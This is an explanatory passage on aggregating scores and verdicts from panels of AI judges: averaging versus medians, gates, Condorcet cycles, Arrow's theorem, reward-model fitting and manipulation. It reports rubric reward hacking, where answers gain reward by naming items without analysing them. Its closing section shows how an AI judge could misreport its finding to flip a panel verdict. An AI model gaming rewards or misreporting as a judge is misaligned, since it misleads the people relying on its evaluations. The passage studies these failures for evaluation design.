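(1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ = Σⱼ wⱼ · (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢⱼ.

The right-hand side is the weighted sum of the average criterion scores. Both sides add the same terms in a different order, so the developer can combine the judges first or the criteria first and get the same result. The proof still works if some judges have more weight than others, provided each judge's weight is the same for every criterion.

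Averaging the judges' scores can give contradictory results if the judges choose their own weights. Suppose Judge 1 puts 80% of the weight on correctness and 20% on style, and scores an answer 10 for correctness and 0 for style. Judge 2 puts 80% on style and 20% on correctness, and scores the same answer 0 for correctness and 10 for style. Both judges' overall scores are 8, so the average overall score is 8. But the average score on each criterion is 5, and any weighted average of two 5s is 5.

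Missing scores can cause the same problem. If one judge gives an item 9 on both criteria, and the other gives it 3 on the first and an unreadable reply on the second, the overall score is 7.5 when each criterion is averaged first (6 and 9), but 6 when each judge's available scores are averaged first (9 and 3). *VoirDire* (2026), a study of methods for combining AI judges, avoids this by excluding an item whenever any judge on the panel lacks a valid score for it.

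The proof also fails when scores are clipped. The usual rubric reward, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* defines it, can include penalties, so it raises negative totals to 0 and lowers totals above 1 to 1. If two judges' totals are −0.2 and 0.6, clipping each total before averaging gives 0.3, but averaging first gives 0.2.

### Medians, minimums, products and pass marks

In this table, three judges score the folder deletion from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The four columns on the right show the results of applying different decision rules to the same scores.

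| | Authorised? | Can be undone? | Average | Minimum | Product | Pass if average is at least 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 | pass |
| Judge 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 16 | fail |
| Judge 3 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 16 | fail |
| **Apply the rule, then combine the judges** | | | **6** | **4** | **32** | **fail** |
| **Average the judges, then apply the rule** | **6** | **6** | **6** | **6** | **36** | **pass** |

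The panel combines scores by averaging and pass-or-fail verdicts by majority vote. Only the "Average" column gives the same result in both orders. If the panel used medians instead of averages, the two orders would give different results in that column too. The median score on each criterion is 8, which gives 8 overall, but the median of the judges' overall scores is 5.

If the rule takes the minimum across criteria, averaging the judges' scores first never gives a lower result than applying the rule first, because the average on every criterion is at least as high as the average of the judges' minimums. If the rule multiplies two criteria, the result of applying the rule first minus the result of averaging first equals the covariance between the judges' scores on the two criteria, which is −4 in this example. When judges who are generous on one criterion tend to be generous on the other,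 the covariance is positive and applying the rule first gives the higher result.

The order stops mattering again if the developer uses the same kind of mean for criteria and judges. Meshkov (2026), in *Adaptive Rigor in AI System Evaluation using Temperature-Controlled Verdict Aggregation*, combines scores with the power mean,

M = ((1/n) Σ xᵢᵖ)^(1/p),

where p sets the strictness. The ordinary average has p = 1, and lower values of p move the result towards the minimum. Using the same p for k criteria and n judges gives ((1/nk) ΣΣ xᵢⱼᵖ)^(1/p) in either order. At the strict extreme, the panel's score is the lowest score that any judge gives on any criterion, which is 2 in the table. This is the numerical version of the whole-panel veto, and one harsh judge can sink a good output.

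### Productivity, employment and GDP

In their article extending Condorcet's theorem to several questions, Dietrich and List give an example with three economists who all accept that GDP equals productivity times employment.

| | Productivity (thousand euros per worker) | Employment (million workers) | GDP (billion euros) | GDP implied by the first two columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 116 | 25 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
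| Expert 2 | 87 | 39 | 3,393 | 3,393 |
| Expert 3 | 106 | 26 | 2,756 | 2,756 |
| **Median** | **106** | **26** | **2,900** | **2,756** |
| **Average** | **103** | **30** | **3,016** | **3,090** |

Each expert's row satisfies the equation, but the medians miss it by 144 billion euros and the averages by 74 billion.

Their Theorem 1 shows that the problem extends beyond these two rules. If some set of values for three or more issues is minimally inconsistent, as productivity of 106, employment of 26 and GDP of 2,900 are here, no rule satisfies all six of the following conditions.

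| Condition | Meaning | Example of a rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule accepts every profile of consistent judges | a median restricted to certain profiles |
| Collective rationality | The combined values are always consistent | median of each issue |
| Anonymity | Swapping two judges changes nothing | copying one judge |
| Pairwise neutrality | If the judges split into two camps with different sets of values, and one camp wins, it would also win if the camps swapped values | lowest score on each issue |
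| Issue-by-issue condition | The combined value for an issue depends only on the judges' values for that issue | closest consistent set of values |
| Reinforcement monotonicity | If a judge switches to the panel's combined values, those values stay the same | average |

Averaging breaks reinforcement monotonicity because any change in a judge's score moves the average, even a switch to the current average. If half of the judges give 10 and half give 20, the average is 15, but it rises when a judge who gave 10 switches to 15. The theorem is therefore compatible with the weighted-sum proof. The lowest-score rule is also consistent when the overall score is a minimum, but it violates pairwise neutrality because the lower of two sets of scores wins no matter which judges support it.

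Dietrich and List regard the issue-by-issue condition and reinforcement monotonicity as the easiest conditions to question. For example, a panel's estimate of GDP might reasonably depend on its members' views on productivity and employment. The argument for keeping both conditions is that rules without them are open to manipulation.

### Two ways to keep the median

One option is the premise-based approach, in which the panel multiplies its median estimates of productivity and employment to get a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. This always satisfies the equation, but the result depends on which issues count as premises. If the panel instead takes medians for employment and GDP, it must put productivity at about 111,500 euros per worker, not 106,000. Dietrich and List warn that a complex system such as the climate may have no obvious premises. A rubric usually has them, because its overall score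 follows from its criteria.

The other option is to use medians only when the judges fall in the same order on every issue, so that for any two judges, the same one always scores at least as high as the other. Dietrich and List call this property comonotonicity. The medians are then the middle judge's own scores, which are consistent, as with yes-or-no judges who differ only in strictness. The economists' estimates don't meet this condition, because Expert 2 gives the lowest estimate of productivity and the highest of employment.

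Averaging can produce inconsistent overall scores even when the judges fall in the same order, from most to least generous, on every criterion. Suppose the overall score is the product of two criterion scores, and three judges give 8 and 8, 5 and 5, and 2 and 2. Each criterion averages 5, so the product of the averages is 25, but the judges' own products (64, 25 and 4) average 31.

### Mean or median for AI judges

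Taking a mean makes sense only if the distances between scores are meaningful. Dietrich and List give the example of temperature, where averaging in Celsius and converting to Fahrenheit gives the same answer as converting first. But an average of earthquake severities depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic, and an average of the grades A, B and C has no meaning until someone assigns numbers to them. Taking a median requires only that the scores can be ordered from low to high.

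Many AI judges use labels that have an order but no fixed distance between them. Meshkov gives the labels "fully", "mostly", "partially", "minor" and "none" the values 1, 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. With these values, an output that three judges all rate "partially" averages 0.70 and beats one rated "fully", "mostly" and "none", which averages 0.63. With evenly spaced values, the second output wins by 0.58 to 0.50. The second output also has the higher median under any numbering that keeps the order, because "mostly" ranks above "partially". However, the choice of numbers can affect the result again when the developer adds scores from several criteria.

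A single number also hides how sure a judge is. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 has the same expected score as one that splits its probability equally between 1 and 5. *JudgeMoE* (2026) keeps this information by combining the judges' probabilities for every possible score before producing a number. That can help if the weight on each judge depends on its probabilities. With fixed weights, taking the weighted average of the judges' expected scores gives the same result, because the order of summing doesn't matter.

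Differences in strictness often have little effect on a ranking by mean score. If one of three judges always scores two points too low, every output loses two-thirds of a point and the ranking stays the same. But if that judge scores only some of the outputs, those outputs can rank too low. A judge who uses the whole scale from 1 to 10 also has more influence on the ranking than two who stay between 7 and 9. A developer can rescale the judges' scores, but any correction for strictness may need redoing after a model update, as Sunkavalli's essay scores suggest.

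Taking the median score limits the influence of a judge with extreme scores, such as one that is much stricter than the others or uses more of the scale.

### What one bad judge can do

*RoPoLL* studies judges that sometimes return a score unrelated to the output. Let αᵢ be the probability that judge i does this, μᵢ the average of its corrupted scores, and y the true score. If the judges are otherwise unbiased, the mean of N judges is off by

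(1/N) Σ αᵢ(μᵢ − y)

on average. A single judge can make this as large as it likes if its corrupted scores have no limit, and adding honest judges doesn't give any fixed protection, because a larger corrupted score cancels the larger N.

Real rubrics have a limited scale, though. If the program rejects scores outside a range of 0 to 4, one of three judges can shift the mean by at most 4/3 of a point. *VoirDire* checks the range and also removes judges that give everything the same score. False scores within the range are harder to catch. For example, some programs record a zero when they can't read a judge's reply. *RoPoLL* reports unreadable replies in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another. The smallest judge failed on 33% of the second benchmark.

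The proposed remedy is to treat each judge's scores on all the criteria as a point and take the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to the judges' points. This helps when a judge's scores look plausible individually but are odd as a set, such as 0 on one criterion and 5 on another when the true scores are both 2.5.

Unlike ordinary medians, the geometric median always keeps the overall score consistent with the criterion scores when the overall score is a weighted sum of them. This is because it is a weighted average of the judges' points, and each judge's weight is the same on every criterion. For the folder scores above, it gives about 6.7 on both criteria and overall.

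The researchers tested it with 13 open-weight judges, from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. They formed panels of three and deliberately corrupted up to half of the individual scores in four ways.

| Type of corruption | Geometric median compared with the mean |
|---|---|
| Wild values, often far outside the scale | error 10 to 1,000 times smaller |
| Random extremes within the scale | error 1.18 instead of 1.45 for one panel, with 30% of scores corrupted |
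| All zeros, or scores reversed | little difference |

The gap was widest with the wild values. On a benchmark with a scale of 0 to 4, the mean's error reached about 4,951, against 9.2 for the geometric median. Even 9.2 is more than twice the length of the scale, and a simple range check would have rejected many of those scores. The gain of about 19% with random extremes is more relevant to a working panel. An ordinary median of each criterion matched the geometric median on everything except the random extremes.

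With no added corruption, the geometric median increased the error by at most 6.4%, and typically by 0.9%. When the researchers added harmless noise centred on the true scores, the mean did slightly better, because averaging cancels such noise efficiently. These losses are small given that the geometric median protects against occasional bad scores, but two corrupted judges on a panel of three can still determine the result.

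A median also doesn't correct mistakes that the judges share. Rao and Callison-Burch examined 84 cases in which the classifier Jev was confidently wrong. The median of the three language models gave the same wrong answer in all 84, even after the researchers increased the models' reasoning effort.

### How often the choice matters

DLawBench, the legal consultation benchmark, shows how much the choice between mean and median can change scores. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 168,383 sets of scores from three judges, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference was between 0.035 and 0.066, depending on what the judges were assessing. It was largest for the two measures that required the most professional judgment (whether the AI lawyer had asked the right questions and whether its memo had addressed the right legal issues). On both, the mean and the median differed by more than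 0.05 in just over half of cases.

Differences of that size matter on a leaderboard where neighbouring models are often less than 0.02 apart, though some will cancel out over many cases. The comparison measures how far apart the rules' results are, not which rule is closer to the experts' opinion. Zhang and colleagues prefer the median because, when the scores are 1, 1 and 0, the median is 1, the score two judges gave, while the mean of 0.67 matches no judge's score.

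That argument works for a single yes-or-no item, but most of DLawBench's scores are shares of items met. As with the Office benchmark's assertions, the median of the judges' shares can be lower than the share of items that a majority passes. A developer who wants the score to reflect the majority's findings therefore has to take a majority vote on each item before calculating the share.

### Letting one criterion pay for another

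A weighted sum avoids mismatches, but it lets a high score on one criterion make up for a failure on another. Meshkov gives the example of a medical answer that correctly lists three symptoms of a heart attack, then recommends seeing a therapist when the patient needs to go to hospital immediately. Three of its four statements are right, so it scores 0.75 and clears a pass mark of 0.7.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured this incentive before any training by editing answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific medical item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the same criteria were scored in all-or-nothing groups, naming an item no longer raised the reward.

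Grouping changes how much a model gains from improving on one criterion. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria, and the model meets each of the first three half the time, independently. Meeting the fourth then earns 12.5% of the group's weight on average, compared with 25% under a plain sum. If the model meets each of the first three 90% of the time, meeting the fourth earns 73%. The reward therefore favours finishing a group over collecting easy points, but a model that is far from finishing gets little credit for progress.

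Some developers use a hard gate instead. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, includes a machining task that scores zero if the cutting path fails a collision check, however accurate the finished shape. *Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on banking work, calculates the weighted share of criteria met and sets it to zero if any mandatory criterion fails. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) allows one essential criterion to be only partly met. It sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1.

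With several judges, a gate makes the order in which their judgments are combined matter again. Suppose three judges each give an output a weighted score of 0.9 before the gate, and two of them find that it fails a mandatory criterion. Averaging the gated scores of 0, 0 and 0.9 gives 0.3, but taking a majority vote on the mandatory criterion first gives 0. A developer who wants the gate to stay hard should vote first. But with three or more mandatory criteria, voting on each one can let through an output that every judge would score zero, just as the premise-based procedure can allow an action that every judge would block.

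Stricter scoring doesn't necessarily match human ratings better. Meshkov compared different settings of the power mean with human ratings on about 200 items from each of three datasets. For the factual accuracy of news summaries, the most lenient setting had a rank correlation of 0.667 with the human ratings, and the strictest had 0.642. For relevance, the ordinary average did best, at 0.480. These gaps are small, and none of the datasets covered medicine or irreversible actions, where the reason for a hard minimum is the harm a failure could do rather than agreement with typical ratings.

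### Do the weights matter?

If the developer keeps a weighted sum, changing the weights may make little difference. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, tested four weighting schemes on 1,500 cases with expert-written criteria. They kept the criteria and the judge's scores on them fixed, and measured how often the total picked the better of two responses.

| Weighting scheme | Accuracy with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge | Accuracy with Llama 3.1 405B as judge |
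|---|---|---|
| Importance score for each criterion | 73.20% | 73.00% |
| Weights passed down through groups of criteria | 72.60% | 71.33% |
| Adjusted weights for individual criteria | 72.20% | 73.27% |
| Adjusted weights within groups | 72.53% | 71.33% |

The best alternative scored 0.27 points higher than simple importance scores, a difference of four cases in 1,500, and the worst scored 1.67 points lower. Qian and colleagues conclude that better criteria matter more than better aggregation. But all four schemes let a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, and none had a gate or a minimum. The study also compared finished responses, whereas training can push a model toward whatever the formula rewards. The damage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* appeared under that kind of pressure, so the two results don't conflict.

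Giving criteria equal weights doesn't guarantee them equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, scored each criterion as the logarithm of the ratio between the judge's probability of "yes" and its probability of "no". They defined a criterion's reward gain as the gap between its average score for responses that meet it and for those that don't. A criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by its gain, so if the gap is larger for spelling than for reasoning, spelling counts for more when the two have equal weights.

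Fan and colleagues found that rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain made rankings worse, even though they used the correct labels to do it perfectly. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of responses ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that a criterion with a small gain is often one the judge can't assess well, and stretching its scores also magnifies the errors. Reducing the scores to yes or no was much worse because it produces many ties, and only 31.4% of groups on the first dataset were ranked entirely correctly.

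Fan and colleagues limited how far any one criterion could separate two responses. They estimate a typical low score and a typical high score from the responses under comparison, and clip scores outside that range. Among the methods they compared, clipping gave the best rankings on every measure, and the best result on a writing benchmark when they used it as a training reward. The limits depend on the other responses in the group, so the same response can earn different scores in different groups. With a panel of judges, the developer would also have to decide whether to clip each judge's scores or their average, because the two can give different totals.

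## When judges compare outputs in pairs

A judge can pick the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one separately. This avoids the problem of judges using a scale differently, but comparisons can also contradict each other. Each comparison is a yes-or-no judgment, and to be consistent, these judgments must fit a ranking. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

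Three outputs make three pairs, and a judge can pick the winners in eight ways. Six of these are rankings, and the other two are cycles, such as "A beats B, B beats C, C beats A". The three judgments in a cycle are minimally inconsistent, meaning they can't all be true but any two of them can. Majority voting on each pair can therefore produce a cycle even when every judge has a consistent ranking.

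### Condorcet's cycle

Condorcet's example needs only three voters. They could be three AI judges, or three criteria that each rank the same answers.

| | Ranking | A better than B? | B better than C? | C better than A? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| Safety | B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| Brevity | C, A, B | yes | no | yes |
| **Majority** | **none** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |

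Whichever answer the developer picks, two of the three criteria favour another answer over it. A single judge can end up in the same circle if it always prefers the answer that wins on more criteria. The votes follow the same pattern as those in the folder table, where each judge accepted two of three incompatible propositions. According to *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues*, Guilbaud already recognised that the wider majority problem generalises Condorcet's.

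When three judges each rank three outputs at random, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% (12 of the 216 possible profiles). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that with three or more random rankings, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as outputs are added. This also holds, within limits, if some outputs tend to rank higher than others. AI judges that share most of their opinions should produce fewer cycles.

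If there are no ties, a developer can find out whether the majority preferences contain a cycle by checking only groups of three outputs. Suppose a longer cycle starts with A beating B and B beating C. If C beats A, those three form a cycle. If A beats C, removing B leaves a shorter cycle, and repeating this eventually produces a cycle of three. Some cycles don't matter to a developer who wants only the best output. Liu and colleagues give an example with four outputs in which three form a cycle but the fourth beats them all.

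### How Arrow's theorem follows

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem is a special case of the result on dictators described earlier, at least for rankings without ties. That result applies to agendas with two properties, and comparisons between three outputs have both.

The comparisons are totally blocked, meaning that chains of conditional entailment link them all. Write A>B for "A is better than B". Given B>C, A>B entails A>C. Given B>A, A>C entails B>C. Continuing in this way gives a loop through all six propositions:

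A>B → A>C → B>C → B>A → C>A → C>B → A>B.

The cycle {A>B, B>C, C>A} shows that the other property holds, because negating its first two comparisons gives the consistent ranking C, B, A.

A rule must therefore copy a single judge if it accepts every set of rankings, always returns a ranking, adopts every unanimous comparison, and decides each pair using only the judges' comparisons of that pair. Pairwise majority meets all of these conditions except always returning a ranking, which is why *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) calls Arrow's theorem a generalisation of Condorcet's paradox. None of the practical methods below decides each pair separately.

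### Cycles within a single AI judge

An AI judge that compares outputs two at a time may have no ranking at all. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, recommend measuring this with a statistic from the study of human judges. If output i wins sᵢ of its comparisons with the other n − 1 outputs, the number of circular triples is

T = C(n, 3) − Σ C(sᵢ, 2),

because every triple that isn't circular has exactly one output that beats the other two. The coefficient of consistency is 1 − T/T_max, where T_max is the largest possible number of circular triples. With many outputs, T_max is about a quarter of all triples. A judge that flips a coin also makes about a quarter of them circular, so its coefficient is close to 0.

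A judge can score a perfect 1 and still be useless, for example if it produces a new random ranking each time. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also measured how well rankings from separate runs agreed. They asked three models to prioritise homeless households for housing and emergency patients for treatment. Llama always produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable.

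In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges' comparisons contradicted one another or the same judges' scores from 1 to 5. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if the two results differed. The table shows the error rates before and after their remedy.

| Judge | Pairs where score and comparison conflict | Sets of four responses with inconsistent comparisons |
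|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% → 29.2% | 32.4% → 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% → 23.8% | 20.3% → 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% → 14.9% | 7.2% → 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% → 22.6% | 11.7% → 2.8% |

These figures overstate how often judges reverse themselves. A pair counts as a conflict if both responses score 4 but one wins the comparison, which is hard to avoid on a five-point scale. Most inconsistent comparisons involved ties, such as when A ties B and B ties C but A beats C, and few were strict cycles.

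For scores, the remedy has the judge give a rating out of 100 and averages the possible ratings, weighted by the judge's probability for each. For comparisons, it totals the judge's probabilities for each result (win, loss or tie) across both orders and takes the most likely one. This produces fewer ties, which by itself removes many inconsistencies. Agreement with the human-checked answers also rose by 1 to 7 percentage points, but that measure counts a tie as an error whenever one response is better. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide.

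### Merging comparisons and removing cycles

In *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that when GPT-4o, an older but capable judge, compared ten answers to each question, its comparisons contained a cycle for 64% of the programming questions and 38% of the maths questions. Ten answers form 120 triples, so if triples were independent, cycles in fewer than 1% of them would be enough to produce the 64% figure.

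Their method, PGED, merges the judges' comparisons and then removes the cycles:

1. For each judge, draw an arrow from the winner of each comparison to the loser.
2. Put all the arrows on one graph, giving each a weight equal to the number of times that result occurred.
3. Remove a set of arrows with the smallest possible total weight that leaves no cycles.
4. Rank each output by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows.

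Finding the best set in step 3 is NP-hard, so PGED uses a shortcut. It builds a ranking by moving outputs with no remaining losses to the front and those with no remaining wins to the back. If neither kind exists, it puts the output with the largest surplus of wins over losses in the next open place from the front. Once the ranking is complete, it deletes every arrow that points against it. For ten outputs, the shortcut is unnecessary because a program can find the exact answer by working through the 1,024 subsets of outputs.

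When every judge compares every pair, the exact version of step 3 is the distance-based rule from earlier, applied to rankings, and it has the same weakness. In Condorcet's example, the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B each require removing arrows with a total weight of 4, so the result depends on how the program breaks the tie.

In the main test, three small judges (Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B) chose among ten answers from the larger Qwen2-72B. The scores are averages over five benchmarks.

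| Method of choosing an answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge | 53.1 |
| Qwen2-72B as the only judge, cycles removed | 55.0 |
| Three small judges, majority vote | 53.7 |
| Three small judges, merged graph with cycles left in | 54.9 |
| Three small judges, PGED | 57.0 |

Removing cycles improved both the single judge and the panel by about two points. The panel's improvement suggests that its merged graph still contained harmful cycles, but Hu and colleagues report cycle rates only for single judges. There is therefore good evidence that individual AI judges produce cycles, but only indirect evidence that panels do.

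The order of the steps also mattered. In a second test, which ranked 30 models, PGED's rankings had an average correlation of 0.725 with the benchmark's own ranking. Removing each judge's cycles before combining the judges' rankings gave 0.673. A weak preference that looks like noise in one judge's graph may have support from the other judges, and cleaning the graphs separately discards it before that support is counted.

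PGED's guarantee assumes that a true ranking exists, possibly with some pairs left unranked, and that each judge independently reverses each true comparison with probability ½ − ε. For N judges and a complete ranking with m pairs, the cleaned graph contains every true comparison with probability at least

1 − 2m·exp(−Nε²/2).

For ten outputs and judges who are wrong about 20% of pairs, this formula gives no guarantee until there are about 100 judges, and reaching 95% takes 167. It also applies to the exact version of step 3, not the shortcut. Real judges' errors aren't independent, either. Kohli found that shared difficulty, where an item is hard for every judge, explained only 6.8% of the nine-judge panel's shortfall in accuracy. The test results are therefore a better reason to use PGED than the theorem.

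Another approach keeps all the comparisons but gives less weight to judges whose verdicts form cycles. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) estimated a noise level for each of eight small judges together with the quality of the outputs, without human labels. Judges with more cycles received higher noise levels. On a summarisation benchmark, the weighted panel's rankings correlated with human ratings at 0.505, compared with 0.494 when all judges counted equally. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, reached 0.504.

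The absence of cycles is also a poor guide to accuracy. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, so this method would rate it as reliable. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges share a consistent bias, the bias can remain in the combined ranking.

Their cycle rates also call for some caution. They report an average of 44% for one criterion on a dialogue benchmark with six responses per conversation, but the maximum is 40% if each pair has one winner, because at most eight of the 20 possible triples can be circular. Their formula can count a triple twice when a judge's answers change with the order in which it sees the responses, which probably explains the excess.

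### What a reward model does with a cycle

Developers often train reward models on comparisons, but scores can't represent a cycle, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A would have to score higher than itself. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties, some set of scores matches every majority preference if and only if there is no cycle. Without a cycle, the majority preferences form a ranking, and any scores that decrease down the ranking match them.

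Training produces scores whether or not there is a cycle. The usual method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that A beats B is 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r_A and r_B are their scores. It then chooses the scores that make the recorded comparisons most likely. In Condorcet's example, the three scores are equal, so the model predicts an even split on every pair, although the actual split was always two to one. The developer cannot tell from the scores that there was a cycle.

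Fitting a reward model can overrule a majority even when the majority's preferences contain no cycle. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that if each output has its own freely chosen score and judges compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank outputs by their average share of wins. This is the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting method. Suppose three judges rank the outputs A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but A wins only 60% of its comparisons. B wins 70%, because all five judges prefer it to C, so the reward model ranks B first.

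Without C, the reward model would put A first. Its ranking of A and B depends on a third output, which is why Arrow's theorem does not rule it out. The result also depends on data preparation, because training on all five judges' comparisons favours B, but taking a majority vote on each pair before training favours A.

A developer can instead train directly on the pairwise preferences, without scores. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix beats in head-to-head comparisons. In Condorcet's example, it would choose each answer a third of the time. If one output beats all the others, it always chooses that one. Mixing outputs makes sense for a chatbot that can vary its replies, but a benchmark or safety gate usually needs a fixed answer.

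This work on reward models mostly concerns human annotators, but its theorems use only the comparisons, so they also cover AI judges that meet the same assumptions. Halpern and colleagues object that fitting a single score treats real differences in people's values as noise. That objection is weaker for AI judges, whose disagreements are more often errors. However, the theory usually assumes that each annotator has a consistent ranking, which many AI judges lack.

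That difference matters when all the judges prefer one output to another. If every judge has a ranking and prefers A to B, then A also beats every output that B beats, so A has the larger share of wins and the higher score. A cyclic judge can break this guarantee. Suppose every judge prefers A to B, B to both C and D, and both C and D to A. With each judge, A wins one comparison and B wins two, so B gets the higher score.

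### Reversing a unanimous preference

Reward models can reverse a unanimous preference even when every judge is consistent. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed this for linear reward models, which score each output with a weighted sum of its features. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extended the result to criteria by treating each written principle as a voter. An answer can then earn a higher reward than one that is more helpful and less toxic.

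The cause is easiest to see with one judge, as in this minimal example from Hollender and Kraiczy, with numbers added. The judge values an output at half its first feature plus its second, and the squares of the fitted weights must sum to 1.

| Output | Features | Value to the judge | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1, 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

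The judge prefers C to B, but the reward model ranks B higher. A differs from the other two mainly in the first feature, and by a large amount, so the best fit puts nearly all the weight on that feature. B and C are so similar that ranking them in the wrong order barely worsens the fit. With several judges, the weights need no explicit limit because disagreement keeps them small. Large weights would produce confident predictions on disputed pairs, and those predictions would contradict at least one judge.

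Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem can still occur with more flexible reward models, namely polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width whose parameters are limited in size. They conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the kind of network behind language models. The proofs use worst-case examples, so they don't show how often trained reward models reverse unanimous preferences.

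Hollender and Kraiczy proved that a linear reward model never reverses a unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions of difference between outputs evenly, all the differences have the same length, and at least two judges value different things. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling the data, but covering all directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting more. Even when all three conditions hold, the model can still overrule a majority.

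*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) instead adds a small correction to each output's linear score. Its program drops some majority preferences to break cycles, then finds the smallest total correction that respects the remaining ones and every unanimous preference. It never has to drop a unanimous preference, because unanimous preferences can't form a cycle when each annotator has a ranking. If AI judges have cyclic preferences, their unanimous preferences can form a cycle, so a developer would first have to remove each judge's cycles.

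The corrections exist only for outputs in the training data and can't help with new ones, so Nasipuri and colleagues also fit the linear part to make fewer mistakes by itself. On a dataset of human preferences, the linear part reversed 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry model. With any method, a developer can easily set aside some pairs on which all the judges agree and count how many the trained reward model ranks backwards.

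## How combined verdicts can be manipulated

Someone can manipulate a panel's verdict even when the panel follows its rules exactly. A judge can misreport its finding. The model under evaluation can keep producing outputs until the judges accept one. The designer can choose the criteria, wording, judges or procedure to get a preferred result.

### A judge that misreports

In the folder example, Judge 2 finds that the user authorised the deletion but that it can't be undone. Judge 2 would block the deletion, but the premise-based procedure allows it because each criterion has two votes. Judge 2 can change the verdict by falsely reporting that the user didn't authorise it.

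| | Authorised? | Can be undone? | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | |
| Judge 2, misreporting | no | no | |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | |
| **Majority** | **no** | **yes** | **block** |

The panel now blocks the deletion, but it disagrees with Judge 2's true views on both criteria instead of just reversibility. Lying therefore helps a judge that cares only about the verdict and hurts one that cares only about the reasons. A judge that gives all three answers equal weight gains nothing by lying, since it disagrees with the panel on two of them either way.

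Dietrich and List's 2007 paper *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* distinguishes judges who care about the reasons from judges who care about the verdict. The premise-based procedure gives judges an incentive to lie if they care about the verdict, but not if they care about the reasons. The conclusion-based procedure gives judges who care about the verdict no incentive to lie, because each has one vote on the verdict and voting against the outcome it wants can only make that outcome less likely.

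If an action is allowed only when both criteria are met, a judge that only wants to block it does best by denying both, and a judge that only wants to allow it does best by accepting both, whatever the other judges do. If every judge acts this way, each criterion passes exactly when most judges want to allow the action, so the premise-based procedure gives the same verdict as the conclusion-based one. The 2007 paper reaches the same conclusion about judges who care only about the verdict. The panel's findings on the criteria then only repeat its verdict, so the developer loses the main benefit of voting on criteria.

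Some rules give judges no incentive to lie. Endriss and colleagues report that Dietrich and List proved this for judges who prefer results closer to their own answers: a rule never rewards lying if and only if it has two properties. The first is the issue-by-issue condition, which stops a judge from influencing one answer by changing another. The second is that extra support for a proposition never makes the panel reject it, so an honest answer can only push the panel in the direction the judge wants. Majority voting has both properties, but it can produce contradictions. The whole-panel veto has both and is also consistent on the folder rubric, though it blocks many good actions.

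### Scores and linked questions

The 2026 article by Dietrich and List extends these results to scores. A rule is manipulable if a judge that disagrees with the panel's value on some issue can move that value towards its own by misreporting, either on that issue or on another. Averaging is easy to manipulate. If three judges honestly score an output 4, 5 and 6, the average is 5. The third judge can raise the average to 6, its own score, by reporting 9, but the median stays at 5.

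According to the paper's Theorem 2, a rule that accepts every profile of consistent judges can be non-manipulable only if it meets the issue-by-issue condition and reinforcement monotonicity. Reinforcement monotonicity means that if a judge switches to the panel's values, the panel's values stay the same. Breaking the first condition can sometimes let a judge gain on one issue by misreporting another, and breaking the second can let a judge gain by misreporting the issue itself.

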